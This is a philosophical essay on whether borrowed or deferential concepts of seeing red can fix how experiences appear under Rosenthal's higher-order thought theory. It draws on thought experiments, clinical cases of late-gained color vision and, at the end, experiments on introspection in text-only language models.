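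If this is right, sighted infants don't learn their first concepts of seeing from anyone. A blind infant would get concepts of hearing and touching in the same way, but not of seeing, because it would have no sights to match with sounds. The argument is not very strong, though. An animal might link the shape with the growl by registering that the thing over there is also making the noise. That would be a thought about the thing in the grass, not about seeing or hearing.

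Sellars suggests another way to get the concept of seeing red. He held that people must have concepts of the colors of physical objects before they can understand what visual sensations are. Rosenthal accepts the general idea, with an adjustment he defends elsewhere. A child who knows which bricks are red, and realizes that her brother chose a red one because he saw its color, has most of what she needs for the concept. A blind child can get this far with some help, since others can tell her which bricks are red and she can notice that her brother knows this without touching them.

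Rosenthal does not say how the infant's concept relates to the one people later express with the words "seeing red". For finer descriptions, at least, the public concept seems to be the important one. Matching sights with sounds would not give anyone the concept of seeing crimson. People learn the word "crimson" from others, and according to Rosenthal it may then affect what looking at a scarf is like for them. But a sighted person who learns the word from a paint chart also learns to pick out the shade herself, and no longer needs others to tell her which things are crimson.

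A blind man's concept also might not be the same as his friend's on this account. Burge held that the community's usage helps determine what a person thinks. For Rosenthal, the content of a thought depends on how the thinker is disposed to move between it and other thoughts, perceptions and actions. (Berger and Brown think that the content of higher-order thoughts is narrow on his view.) Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, on theories of this type, no two people could ever think exactly the same thing, because no two people have exactly the same dispositions. Rosenthal answers that most of these differences are too small to matter, and that we call things the same when we can find no relevant difference between them. But the difference between the two men is not small, since only the friend can look at a tomato and conclude that it is red.

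Rosenthal suggests in passing that such a theory may help explain the shortcomings of large language models, because their dispositions are "highly limited and local". That no longer describes the leading models well, since they can prove difficult theorems and work on software for hours. But a text-only model, like the blind man, has no dispositions that lead from seeing something red to the thought that it is red. Unlike him, it also lacks connections with touch and hearing.

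### Whether there is any mental red

The philosopher Alex Byrne denies that there are mental qualities of the kind Rosenthal describes. Rosenthal holds that the word "red" has two meanings, one for the color of tomatoes and one for the mental quality. In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, Byrne argues that "red" would have both meanings if there were mental qualities, but that it does not have both.

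Some evidence for the second meaning is that people talk about red afterimages, such as the patch someone may see on a white wall after staring at a bright shape. An afterimage doesn't reflect light, so it can't be red in the way a tomato is. Rosenthal concludes that "red" here describes the experience. Byrne replies that people who talk about an afterimage mean the patch that seems to be on the wall, not their experience of it. There may be no such patch, in which case nothing is red in either sense. People also say that an afterimage is exactly the same shade as a tomato. Byrne thinks that if "red" had two meanings, this would sound as odd as saying that you and a low-carb diet are both healthy. Rosenthal also appeals to the phrase "red experience", but Byrne says that hardly anyone except philosophers uses it and that it is an idiom, like "red tape".

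Byrne seems to be right about the word, but mental qualities might exist without having a name. He replies that higher-order thought theory requires people to be aware of them all the time, so one would expect a word for them. Yet people could be aware of mental red without using "red" in a special sense. Berger and Brown suggest that the higher-order thought is roughly that one is aware of perceptible red in a distinctively visual way, and here "red" means the color of the tomato. The argument from shades of paint does not depend on the word either, because a person who can tell A from B must be in different states when she looks at them, whatever she calls them. Byrne could accept this and say that the states differ only in which color they make her aware of.

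Byrne admits that higher-order thought theory could survive without mental qualities, but thinks there would be less reason to believe it. He agrees with Rosenthal that being conscious of certain qualities explains what an experience is like. If these qualities do not belong to the experience, the obvious candidate for such a quality is the redness of the tomato. Byrne therefore prefers a theory that the American philosopher Fred Dretske once held, on which seeing a tomato is conscious because it makes the person aware of the tomato and its color, even if she is not aware that she is seeing it.

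Rosenthal objects that all seeing would then be conscious, including blindsight. Byrne accepts that all seeing would be conscious and, drawing on work by the philosopher Ian Phillips, questions the evidence that some seeing is unconscious. People with blindsight may have very poor conscious vision and be reluctant to say that they see anything. A patch that someone fails to notice may affect how her brain processes the next one without her having perceived the first patch's color. The dispute is unsettled, but most philosophers agree with Rosenthal that unconscious perception occurs.

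If Byrne is right, it should be easier to learn the concept of seeing red from other people. A person would need only the concept of seeing and the concept of red as the color of tomatoes and fire engines, because there would be no mental red to know about. But the concept would not determine what seeing a tomato is like for her. That would depend on her being aware of the tomato's color, whether or not she had any thought about seeing it.

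## Whether a concept fixed by others can determine how one's own state appears

Ball's account of concepts and Rosenthal's theory of consciousness are both plausible but hard to combine. If both are right, a concept someone borrowed from her neighbors could determine how her visual state appears to her.

The argument has three premises:

1. A person who relies on others for the meaning of "seeing red" can have the same concept of seeing red as they do.
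2. Two thoughts that combine the same concepts in the same way have the same content, apart from whom "I" refers to.
3. What a conscious state is like for a person depends only on the content of her higher-order thought about it.

Rosenthal comes close to stating the third premise. Berger and Brown quote his remark that what a state is like is "a matter of how one's HOT [higher-order thought] represents that state". Suppose that a woman with only a borrowed concept of seeing red thinks that she is seeing red. Suppose also that her thought meets Rosenthal's other conditions, which are that she asserts it and does not seem to infer it. The premises then imply that her state is like the state of anyone else who thinks the same.

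This is odd because people who defer may know very little. Putnam's concept of an elm would not have helped him picture one. If the concept of seeing red is similar, a person can have it without any idea of how red looks. Yet in her higher-order thought, the same concept would have to determine how red looks to her.

Someone who has visual states of red but only a borrowed concept of them is a clearer test of the argument than a man blind from birth. The blind man's thoughts about seeing red normally fail Rosenthal's conditions, and he has no visual state for them to describe.

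### Marianna's guess

Marianna, who moves from black-and-white surroundings to a room with unlabeled colors, is such a person. In the original story, *What Mary Couldn't Know* (Nida-Rümelin 1995), she has agreed not to leave the house where she has always lived, and psychologists have it redecorated with walls and tables of every color. Nobody tells her what the colors are called, and the psychologists keep her from seeing anything that would reveal their names, such as tomatoes, photographs of landscapes and the sky. Then they show her a blue, a red, a green and a yellow slide and ask which color normal people see when they look at the sky. She has heard how beautiful the sky is on a summer's day, and the red slide impresses her most, so she points to that one.

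Marianna would still say that the sky appears blue to people with normal sight, because she trusts the people who told her so and means by "blue" what they mean. But if she tried to imagine how the sky appears to them, she would imagine it red. Nida-Rümelin therefore distinguishes two kinds of belief about colors. Marianna believes "nonphenomenally" that the sky appears blue, and she believes "phenomenally" that it appears red. In ordinary life, people who have one kind of belief also have the matching belief of the other kind, so nobody needs to ask which is meant.

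Extending Nida-Rümelin's story raises a problem for higher-order thought theory. Suppose Marianna stays in the house for another year and grows sure of her guess. Eventually she thinks "I see blue" as soon as she looks at the red slide, without seeming to infer it. If this thought contains the concept of seeing blue that she borrowed from others, and the thought's content determines what her state is like, the red slide must now look to her as the sky looks to them. That is very hard to believe, because her mistake about what people call the color should not change how the slide looks to her.

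On Rosenthal's theory, a higher-order thought can misdescribe its target state, and the state then appears as the thought describes it. So he can't dismiss the case on the ground that Marianna's thought is false. He would have to say that some other thought makes her aware of what she sees, or that "blue" in this thought does not express the concept she borrowed.

### A concept of her own

One way to avoid the conflict is to say that sighted people have a second concept of seeing red, besides the one they share with the blind, and that their higher-order thoughts use this second concept. Chalmers's distinction between community concepts and pure phenomenal concepts allows for this. On this view, Marianna has her own concept of the experience the red slide gives her, and she wrongly connects it with the word "blue". The slide looks red to her throughout, because her own concept stays the same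 while her opinion about the word changes.

It is less clear where she got this concept. Rosenthal can't say that it came from consciously seeing red, because on his theory consciously seeing red already requires a suitable concept. He needs to explain her first day in the redecorated house, when the red slide already impressed her but she could not yet apply any color word by looking.

He could say that vision supplies what she needs before she is conscious of the color. Her visual system can distinguish the four slides because they produce different mental qualities, which on his theory need not be conscious. This might enable her to think of one slide as unlike the grays she knows and unlike the other three. Such comparisons could make her aware of its color, and they would become finer as she saw more colors. This account is consistent, but it implies that very little of her concept would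 come from other people. "I see red" would then be a misleading way to express her thought, since those words also express the thought of someone who got the concept only from others.

Nida-Rümelin would reject the first premise for a different reason. She denies that everyone with nonphenomenal beliefs about red shares a single nonphenomenal concept of red. She says in a note that they share instead the way they acquired their beliefs and the place of those beliefs in the life of a language community. This would remove the conflict, because a borrowed word would come with no concept that could enter a higher-order thought. But it is harder to see how she could then explain Mary's reasoning in her black-and-white room. Mary can infer from what she knows about seeing red that someone who sees a tomato is having one experience rather than another, and people normally reason with concepts.

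The first premise follows almost directly from Ball's assumptions. Ball assumes that we must count concepts in a way that broadly fits everyday reports of what people believe, and he infers that different people can share concepts. If it is true to say that Marianna believes the sky is blue, she has the concept of blue. But Rosenthal uses concepts to explain how a person's mental states appear to her, and everyday reports are not designed for that. As Pitt points out, these reports mostly help us anticipate what others will do, and for this it is often enough to know what someone is thinking about. So a report can be useful without specifying exactly how she thinks of it. The conflict may therefore arise because Ball and Rosenthal mean different things by "concept".

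### Whether mastery would help

Someone who wants to keep a single concept of seeing red could say that it determines how things appear only to people who have mastered it. Marianna has the concept of seeing blue but cannot recognize the experience, so her thought "I see blue" does not affect how the slide looks.

Rosenthal's examples of learning fit this proposal quite well. If a waiter tells a diner that his wine is tannic, the diner can repeat the remark, and he may defer to the waiter about what "tannic" means. The wine presumably tastes the same to him as before. If it later tastes different, that will be after he has practiced telling tannic wines from others, and by then he no longer needs to defer to the waiter.

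But he had the concept before he mastered it. If mastering it changed what tasting the wine was like without changing the content of his thought "I taste something tannic", then content is not the only thing that determines what a state is like. Representationalism is the view that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. Berger and Brown call Rosenthal's theory an "impure" kind of representationalism because content alone is not enough. The thought must also be assertoric, for example. But a person's asserting that she sees red helps to determine whether she is conscious of seeing it, and adds nothing to how red looks. Mastery, by contrast, would have to affect how red looks, or else it would just be another condition for being conscious of seeing red at all.

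Treating mastery as a condition for being conscious gives the right result about Marianna's mistaken thought. But it does not explain why the slide looked red to her on her first day, when she had not mastered any concept of a hue. She would still need a concept of her own for the slide to look red to her.

### Two women and a vase

Instead of requiring mastery, one could say that only the narrow content of a higher-order thought affects how a state appears.

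Rosa and Vera are exactly alike inside and have normal color vision. They live in different countries, where people speak languages that sound just like English but draw the line between red and orange in different places. On a scale from 0 (pure red) to 10 (pure orange), "red" covers shades up to 6 in Rosa's country and up to 4 in Vera's. Neither woman has ever talked to anyone about the shades between pure red and pure orange. Each now looks at a vase of shade 5 and thinks "I see red", and each would accept correction from her neighbors.

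If Burge is right, their thoughts have different contents. Rosa correctly thinks she sees a shade between 0 and 6, while Vera mistakenly thinks she sees one between 0 and 4. If these contents determined what seeing the vase is like, the vase would look different to the two women, presumably somewhat redder to Vera. But they would choose the same paint to match it and describe it in the same words. We could discover a difference only by asking their neighbors how they use the word "red".

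Communities plausibly help to draw the lines between color categories. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested macaques, which encode color much as people do. The monkeys did not share a set of color categories, though one had a category of its own. The researchers concluded that a group needs something like language to agree on its categories.

Learning where a color boundary falls might also affect how colors look. Researchers have tested whether two colors seem more different when a boundary runs between them. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports no such effect at the boundary between purple and pink, whatever the size of the difference. It also mentions the psychologists Witzel and Gegenfurtner's suggestion that these effects occur because people attend to differences in the colors' names. But any effect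 of learning on Rosa's brain would also be present in Vera's. So these experiments can help to show whether concepts influence how colors look, but not whether the neighbors' use of a word does.

One could accept that the vase looks different to the two women. Some philosophers think that people who are alike inside can have different experiences. For Dretske and Tye, an experience represents whatever property it tracks in suitable conditions, so it depends partly on the person's surroundings. But the surfaces around a person affect her eyes, whereas Vera's neighbors have never affected her response to shade 5. Accepting the difference would mean that if they gradually came to call the shade red, the way the vase looked to her would change, even if she never heard about the new usage.

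Rosenthal has a further reason not to accept this, because he rejects undetectable color inversion. Berger and Brown write that on his view "any difference in how individuals perceive things is in principle detectable". This is a claim about mental qualities, so it does not strictly rule out a hidden difference in what seeing the vase is like. But it would be strange to reject hidden differences between people's mental qualities while allowing hidden differences in how those qualities appear to them.

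Someone who relies on narrow content would accept the result in a milder form and say that only the descriptions differ. "The vase looks red to her" might be true of Rosa in her language and false of Vera in hers, although the vase looks exactly the same to both.

### Berger and Brown's narrow reading

Berger and Brown hold that Rosenthal's theory is already narrow in this sense. They illustrate the distinction between wide and narrow with a community of people who, when they look at grass, have the experience you would call "red" but call it "green". If you look at a tomato while one of them looks at grass, then on a narrow view the two of you have the same experience, because your internal states are the same, even though you are seeing different colors.

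The example is not ideal for testing a theory about thoughts. You think "I see red" and the other person thinks "I see green", and these words may be connected with different beliefs, so the two thoughts may differ in content even if all content is narrow. Rosa and Vera are a cleaner test because they use the same word and their beliefs are the same in every internal respect.

Berger and Brown argue for the narrow reading from Rosenthal's view that a suitable higher-order thought is enough for an experience, even if the state the thought is about does not exist. They infer that "HOT duplicates are phenomenal duplicates", meaning that people with the same higher-order thoughts have the same experiences, and conclude that Rosenthal's theory is narrow.

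The conclusion does not follow, because Rosa and Vera may have different higher-order thoughts even though they are alike inside. Burge would say that the contents of their thoughts differ. Berger and Brown's principle concerns people who have the same thoughts, so we cannot apply it to Rosa and Vera until we know whether theirs are the same.

The content of a thought can depend on a community even when there is nothing for the thought to pick out. Burge's patient could believe that he had arthritis when all his joints were healthy. He would have no arthritis, but his belief would still be about arthritis because of how other people use the word. Likewise, a child who thinks there is a unicorn in the garden may rely on others for what unicorns are, even though unicorns have never existed.

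Berger and Brown's definitions make this easy to overlook. They call a view wide if it says that external relations to the things represented determine content, and narrow if it says that content is determined internally. These definitions leave out a community that affects what someone's thought is about without being what the thought is about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead defines internalism as the view that contents depend only on properties of our bodies, such as our brains. The two ways of classifying views give different results for higher-order thoughts, because the target of such a thought is a state of the thinker. Rocco Gennaro, whose version of the theory Berger and Brown classify as wide, holds that the content of a higher-order thought includes its target, which is as much inside the person as the thought is.

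Berger and Brown may still be right about Rosenthal, because he takes a thought's content to depend on the thinker's dispositions. Rosa and Vera have the same dispositions, including the disposition to accept correction, and differ only in the corrections they would receive. If these dispositions determine content, the women's thoughts have the same content and the vase looks the same to both. But by the same reasoning, Burge's patient would think the same thing about his thigh in both communities. So Rosenthal would have to reject Burge's view of the patient or say, as Loar did, that beliefs also have wide content. Berger and Brown allow for something similar in a note, saying that an experience might also have a content that involves the actual objects and colors around the person but does not determine what the experience is like.

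They also describe Rosenthal's theory as "Fregean", after the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what a thought is about from how the thinker thinks of it. Their evidence is the contrast between "I see red" and "I see crimson". However, seeing crimson is a more specific property than seeing red, so she attributes a different property to herself in each thought. A philosopher who didn't use Frege's distinction could tell the thoughts apart just as easily.

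Marianna is a better example. She can think of seeing blue as the experience people have when they look at the sky. When she looks at the blue slide, she can also think of it as the experience she is having, without realizing that these are the same experience. If how she thinks of an experience affects how it appears to her, a concept borrowed from others and a concept of her own could have different effects, even though both refer to seeing blue.

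This removes the conflict, but a borrowed concept then contributes very little to how her state appears. If Recanati is right about deferential concepts, such a concept would make her visual state appear to her only as whatever people call "seeing red", which doesn't describe how red looks. Chalmers's version of Fregean content would not help either. On his view, an experience of a color represents something like "the property that causes experiences of this type in me", but a theory meant to explain what experiences are like can't presuppose types of experience. For this reason, Berger and Brown say they use "Fregean" in a more modest sense.

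### People who see color late

Some real people have come close to Marianna's situation. In the 1720s, the English surgeon William Cheselden, in *An Account of Some Observations Made by a Young Gentleman*, described a 13-year-old boy with cataracts who could not remember ever seeing properly. Before the operation, the boy could tell black, white and scarlet apart in a good light and knew their names. When he saw these colors afterwards, he did not think they were the ones he had known by those names. He thought scarlet was the most beautiful color, and Marianna chose the red slide for the same reason.

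*The Case of S.B.* (Gregory and Wallace 1963) describes a man who lost his sight at about ten months and received corneal grafts at 52. He said that his only visual memories were of red, white and black. He could name these three colors immediately after the operation but tended to be confused about the others, although he must have heard their names all his life.

S.B. seems to have been able to name only colors he had seen, and decades of conversation seem not to have taught him to recognize the rest, though Gregory and Wallace could not establish how much he had seen before the grafts. His sister remembered him pointing to large white objects as a small child, apparently without any awareness of color. As an adult he may have seen red during eye examinations, in which a moving light makes the patient see the blood vessels of the retina as a red pattern, and the doctors probably used the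 word "red" when they asked him about it. Either way, we cannot tell from his confusion how the colors he could not name looked to him.

People with achromatopsia resemble Marianna more closely, because they can see, but only in blurry shades of gray. In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023) studied an inherited form in which the cones of the eye do not work. Patients see only with their rods, which cannot distinguish colors. Four patients who had received gene therapy in one eye had noticed no dramatic change in their vision, but tests showed that red objects now looked different to them.

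These patients must have heard about red all their lives, yet ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color* reports that they often said they had no appropriate words for what they saw. They described red as glowing or shining, or as seeming to lie on a different plane from other things, according to the article's reprint by CFHU, a Canadian organization that supports the Hebrew University.

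The simplest explanation is that their visual states changed and they noticed, and that the borrowed concept of seeing red played no part. Rosenthal could instead say that red may have appeared to them as a glow, or as something on another plane, because those were the concepts they could apply, which would fit his theory well. But people who saw something unfamiliar would also use the closest words they had, so the descriptions do not favor either explanation.

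It is also uncertain whether the patients had the visual states that other people have when they look at tomatoes. McKyton and colleagues conclude that the patients' color perception was very limited compared with that of sighted people. ScienceAlert suggests that rod signals may have interfered with the treated cones, and that the patients could detect red because rods hardly respond to it.

Other studies have tested how well people can tell colors apart after gaining sight. In *Color vision in sight recovery individuals* (2019), Pitchaimuthu, Sourav and colleagues asked 12 people born with dense cataracts in both eyes to arrange 15 colored caps in order. The participants had had surgery at ages ranging from four months to 18 years, and they ordered the caps as accurately as 14 people with normal sight. Pitchaimuthu and colleagues also describe a 2015 study of children who had surgery between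 the ages of about five and ten. Some had trouble telling similar colors apart in the first weeks, but children tested more than a year after surgery did as well as a comparison group.

*Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024) found that ten children who gained sight late relied heavily on color to recognize things. So color can become useful to people who heard about it for years before they saw it. In Rosenthal's terms, these people clearly have the relevant mental qualities. But putting caps in order requires no color words, and none of these studies tested whether people in their first days of sight could name a range of colors they had only heard about.

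### Coleman's quotational theory

Sam Coleman has proposed a version of higher-order thought theory in which a person can see red consciously without a concept of red. He thinks that Rosenthal's theory gives higher-order thoughts too large a role. To explain why, he imagines a purple canvas in a gallery. A hidden camera films the canvas, and a hidden projector casts a perfect three-dimensional image of it back onto its surface. A visitor believes that she is looking at the canvas. Someone steals it overnight, but the projector keeps running from a recording, and when she returns the next day she notices no difference. On the second day she sees the projection, which is just what she saw on the first, so she never saw the canvas itself.

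Coleman argues that on Rosenthal's theory, a higher-order thought determines everything about how things appear, so the visual state it is about contributes nothing. He does not think this refutes the theory, because Rosenthal sets out to explain how a person's mental life appears to her. But it means that we are never conscious of our visual states themselves, and many people hoped the theory would explain how we are conscious of them.

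Coleman's alternative starts from sentences that contain the thing they are about. If someone paints "under construction" on a bridge, the bridge and the words together mean that this bridge is under construction, without any word for the bridge. He suggests that a higher-order thought is a similar frame, roughly "This state is present: '___'", with the visual state itself in the blank. The frame has no content about color. When it encloses a visual state of red, the person becomes conscious of that state, with whatever quality it has.

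On this theory, the red slide looks red to Marianna whether she calls it red, calls it blue or doesn't name its color. The vase looks the same to Rosa and Vera because their visual states are the same. Other people's use of color words affects only what the women think and say about their experiences. The theory resembles the account of phenomenal concepts on which a thought contains a sample of an experience. The difference is that Coleman's frame encloses a state that is not yet conscious and makes it conscious by enclosing it.

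Externalists explain how people know their own thoughts in a similar way. On Twin Earth, a man who wants a drink of the local liquid, XYZ, can know what he wants without knowing any chemistry. The content of his desire is part of his thought about it, so he can't be mistaken about whether he wants XYZ or water. His thought can include that content because the desire is made of concepts, which the thought can reuse. A visual state is not made of concepts, so Coleman needs something like quotation instead.

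Rosenthal would object that mental qualities cannot combine to form thoughts as concepts do, which he argues in a passage that Berger and Brown quote. A person can infer from the thought that something is red that it is not green, but she cannot infer anything from mental red itself. Coleman could answer that quotation marks can enclose things that are not words. The philosopher Katalin Balog once joked that one could put a cat between them and everyone would understand. But people understand the joke because they already know what quotation marks are for, and Coleman admits that he has not yet explained what mental quotation is or how a brain could do it.

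Coleman's theory also has trouble with some of the evidence for Rosenthal's. In Raffman's experiment, participants' vision registered differences between patches that looked identical to them. If a visual state presents itself with all its qualities, they should have noticed these differences. Coleman could say that the frame encloses only part of what vision registers, but he would then have to explain what selects that part. He would also have to say that a wine course changes people's states of taste, not just their awareness of those states, which may well be true.

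### What would settle the matter

No experiment on Rosa and Vera could show whether the vase looks different to them, because any test would give the same result for both. Higher-order thought theorists have to decide what determines the content of the thought "I see red". If the neighbors' use of the word "red" helps to determine it, the theorists must either accept that the vase looks different to the two women or stop saying that content alone determines what a state is like.

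Suppose Vera's neighbors tell her that the vase is orange, and she believes them. If we then asked whether it had looked orange to her before, she would probably say that it looks just as it did and that she had been calling the color by the wrong name. She would be more like Marge, who meant facets all along, than like Burge's patient, who changed his mind about his thigh. She defers to her neighbors about which shades count as red, but they have no authority over how the vase looks to her. This suggests that if a concept makes her aware of how the vase looks, it is not the deferential one.

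Experiments could test whether learning a concept changes how colors look, and the best participants would be people who have just gained color vision. Before anyone taught them which colors were which, researchers could ask them to name colors they had only heard about, to match and sort samples, and to describe what they saw. The researchers could then teach two groups different boundaries between neighboring colors, using invented words so that nobody learned ordinary color words wrongly. If the groups then described the same shade differently but still matched it to the same samples, the result would be hard to interpret. Coleman would say that the shade looked the same to both groups and that only their words had changed. Rosenthal could say that its look had changed but the unconscious qualities guiding the matching had not.

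## Thoughts of seeing red where there is no visual state

Marianna, Rosa and Vera all have visual states for their thoughts to describe. A man blind from birth and a text-only model have none. If either thought "I am seeing red", it would be an empty higher-order thought, one whose target state does not exist. Rosenthal accepts that such thoughts are possible, since people can think about things that do not exist. Higher-order theorists disagree about whether someone with an empty thought of seeing red would have an experience of red or no experience at all.

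Lane and Liang (2008), in *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation*, point out that Rosenthal's theory gives no grounds for thinking that a target could be supplied by the parts of the blind man's brain that sighted people use for vision. On this theory, mental red is whatever lets someone pick out red things by sight, and no brain state has ever done that for him.

### Whether the target has to exist

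The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents consciousness as a relation between two states, neither of which is conscious by itself. On this view, a perception of red becomes conscious when the person has a suitable thought about it, so a thought of seeing red makes nothing conscious if there is no visual state. Gennaro defends a version in which the thought and its target are parts of a single complex state.

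In *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, Berger and Brown defend a nonrelational reading, which they also find in Rosenthal's work. On this reading, a suitable thought is enough for an experience. They argue that consciousness is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to her, and that appearances can mislead. Just as there can seem to be an apple on the table when there is none, or a short man can think he is tall, a person can seem to herself to be seeing red when she is not. They therefore reject the common assumption that having an experience means being in an actual mental state that has the property of being conscious.

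Lane and Liang find both readings in Rosenthal. In 1997 he wrote that a thought cannot make a state conscious if the state does not exist. In 2005 he wrote that there can be something it is like for a person to be in a state that does not occur. The remarks are compatible if the first is about the state and the second about the person.

Rosenthal also argues that there is no sharp line between a thought that misdescribes its target and one that has no target. The worse the description, the more natural it is to say that the thought is about a state that isn't there. This is a challenge for anyone who accepts that thoughts can misdescribe their targets and still determine what an experience is like. Gennaro avoids this challenge by holding that the thought within a conscious state is always accurate, but that claim needs its own argument.

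The transitivity principle doesn't settle whether awareness could produce an experience without any seeing. As Berger and Brown state it, a person has an experience only if she is aware of being in some mental state. The case of the distracted driver supports this requirement, but it doesn't suggest that awareness could produce an experience on its own.

### The objections of Neander and Block

Karen Neander raised a related difficulty in 1998, which Lau and Brown illustrate in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* with a woman who has a visual state of red but a higher-order thought that she sees blue. If she experiences red, the thought seems irrelevant to what her experience is like, and if she experiences blue, the visual state seems irrelevant. Rosenthal accepts that she experiences blue. He can still say that visual states usually cause the thoughts about them and guide behavior. But if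 the visual state contributes nothing to what her experience is like, it seems that her experience could be the same without it.

In 2011 Block used this consequence against the transitivity principle. When the higher-order thought is empty, there is no visual state to be conscious. If the woman has an experience anyway, the conscious state must apparently be the thought itself. The principle would then require her to be aware of having that thought, but she can have it without being aware of it.

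Rosenthal replies that the nonexistent state is conscious in the sense that she seems to herself to be in it. Lau and Brown compare the state to a letter of complaint that someone wrongly believes a colleague has written. The letter is about university policy even though it doesn't exist. Brown prefers to say that there is something it is like to have the higher-order thought, but never something it is like to be in the visual state. Lau and Brown admit that some readers find Rosenthal's answer unacceptable.

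Block's objection is much weaker if the theory is about people instead of states, because the woman can be conscious of herself as seeing red whether or not she sees it. But the theory was originally meant to explain how conscious seeing differs from nonconscious seeing, and this version is less attractive for that purpose because nobody is seeing anything in the empty case.

### Dental patients, hallucinations and voices

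Defenders of the nonrelational reading say that experiences without a matching target actually occur. Some dental patients feel pain during drilling even though an anesthetic or nerve damage should prevent it. The usual explanation is that they are frightened and can feel the drill vibrating. Rosenthal says that the patients' higher-order thoughts misrepresent this fear and vibration as pain. Once someone explains what is happening, the patients stop feeling pain, but they still remember the earlier drilling as painful.

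Lane and Liang suggest that patients may just be using the wrong word, since fear and vibration are unpleasant, as pain is. Either way, there is a state that the patient's thought is about, so in dental fear the patient is at most misdescribing that state.

Charles Bonnet syndrome comes closer to a case of empty thought. People with the syndrome have vivid hallucinations of faces, objects and patterns, but they think clearly and know that what they see is not real. Lau and Brown focus on rare cases of patients with damage to the primary visual cortex. Block has favored the view that conscious vision depends on signals returning to this area from other visual areas. If he is right, these patients have visual experiences without the visual states that should underlie them.

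However, none of the patients had lost the whole visual cortex, and Lau and Brown themselves think visual states are more likely to occur in the other visual areas. So the cases challenge Block's view of the brain, but they don't show that anyone has had a visual experience without any visual state.

The same is true of an experiment by Rahnev and colleagues that Lau and Brown describe. The researchers made striped patterns stronger in places where people were not paying attention, so that people could detect them equally well in attended and unattended places. People nevertheless said more often that they saw a pattern in the unattended places. Their experience may have gone beyond the visual information they received, but they were still receiving some.

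Lane and Liang looked for cases with no target at all. People with Anton's syndrome are blind because of brain damage but insist they can see, and some of them also hallucinate. One such patient hallucinated during alcohol withdrawal and believed his sight had come back. Lane and Liang also report that about half of congenitally deaf people with schizophrenia say they hear voices and describe their loudness, pitch or accent.

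The deaf patients are the closest parallel to a blind man who thinks he is seeing red, because they presumably learned what hearing is from other people. But Lane and Liang acknowledge that it is unclear what the patients mean by the signs translated as "heard" and "voices". A patient might mean only that someone seemed to be addressing him.

Lane and Liang don't think these cases help Rosenthal, even if the experiences are real. In Rosenthal's wine course example, students learn a concept and then the wine tastes different to them. But the deaf patient hears voices without learning any new concept, and he doesn't believe he can hear. His thoughts about hearing seem to be a response to the experience rather than its source. The nonrelational reading also doesn't predict when empty thoughts will occur. Rosenthal mentions wishful thinking as a cause of mistaken higher-order thoughts, but wishing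 to see does not give blind people visual experiences.

They also complain that it is ad hoc to appeal to a target in ordinary cases but not in difficult ones. This does not apply to Berger and Brown, who hold that the thought is sufficient in every case. But they still need to explain why people so rarely have empty thoughts of seeing.

### A blind man in a fever

A man blind from birth can have the words "I am seeing red" in mind in several ways, most of which do not count even on the nonrelational reading. If he says them as a line in a play, he is not asserting that he sees red. If he believes he is seeing red because a neurologist told him so, he knows he has inferred it, so the theory excludes the thought.

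Suppose instead that he has a high fever and is suddenly convinced that he is seeing red. He is not pretending, and he is not aware of having inferred it from anything. He may have inferred it unconsciously, since many people blind from birth associate red with heat, but Rosenthal's theory allows for unconscious inference, so this thought would count.

On a relational reading, the man has a false belief about himself and no experience of red. On the nonrelational reading, he has an experience as of seeing red. If his borrowed concept is the same as a sighted person's, and the content of the thought determines what the experience is like, then his experience is just like a sighted person's. He would have learned what seeing red is like from a fever, without having any visual state, even though decades of conversation could not teach him this. Berger and Brown could accept this result, but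 it is a serious drawback of the nonrelational reading.

They could avoid it by denying that his concept is good enough. If only narrow content matters, a borrowed concept does not specify how red looks, so it is unclear what the experience would be like.

Lau and Brown suggest that a higher-order thought might determine how vivid an experience seems, while the visual state it refers to supplies the particular color. Without the visual state, the person would seem to see color, but no particular color. They think peripheral vision is often like this. On this view, the feverish man could seem to himself to see vividly without learning anything about red.

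But Lau and Brown don't argue strongly for this view, and they point out a drawback. Standard higher-order thought theory says pain is painful because the person's thought contains the concept of pain. If the thought only refers to another state, that explanation isn't available.

It would be hard to find out what had happened by asking the man afterwards. He might say he had been sure he was seeing red, but this could describe either an experience or just a strong conviction. Lau and Brown think it would be outlandish to deny that clear-headed people with Charles Bonnet syndrome have the visual experiences they report, but a feverish man who has never seen anything is a much less reliable witness.

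### The sentence "I see red"

A text-only model can easily produce the sentence "I see red". It might do so when writing dialogue for a sighted character, or because people often write such things in similar contexts. Neither requires the model to have any thought about itself.

The sentence could even have the right kind of internal cause without expressing such a thought. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, imagines researchers asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model might naturally begin with "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because of the stimulation. Its answer would be true, but it might not have registered anything about its own state before giving it.

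Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state. The model must not have inferred the description from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must have an internal representation of the state as a state of its own. Lindsey notes that others call such a representation a higher-order thought.

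A text-only model that says "I see red" fails the first condition, because it isn't seeing anything. That would be decisive on a relational reading, but on the nonrelational reading a false thought is enough, so what matters is whether the model represents itself as seeing red. For Rosenthal, the "I" in such a thought only has to distinguish the thinker from other things.

### Experiments on introspection in models

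Researchers have directly changed models' internal states to test whether the models can report on them. Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, recorded a model's internal activity just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about dust." He subtracted its average activity for other words, leaving a pattern that represented the concept of dust. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

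Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models at the time, performed best. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20 percent of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have relied on seeing the word in its own answer. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, and says he has not shown it directly.

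In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large text-only models. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 percent of its coherent answers and Llama in up to 32 percent, depending on where in the model the injection was made. But neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

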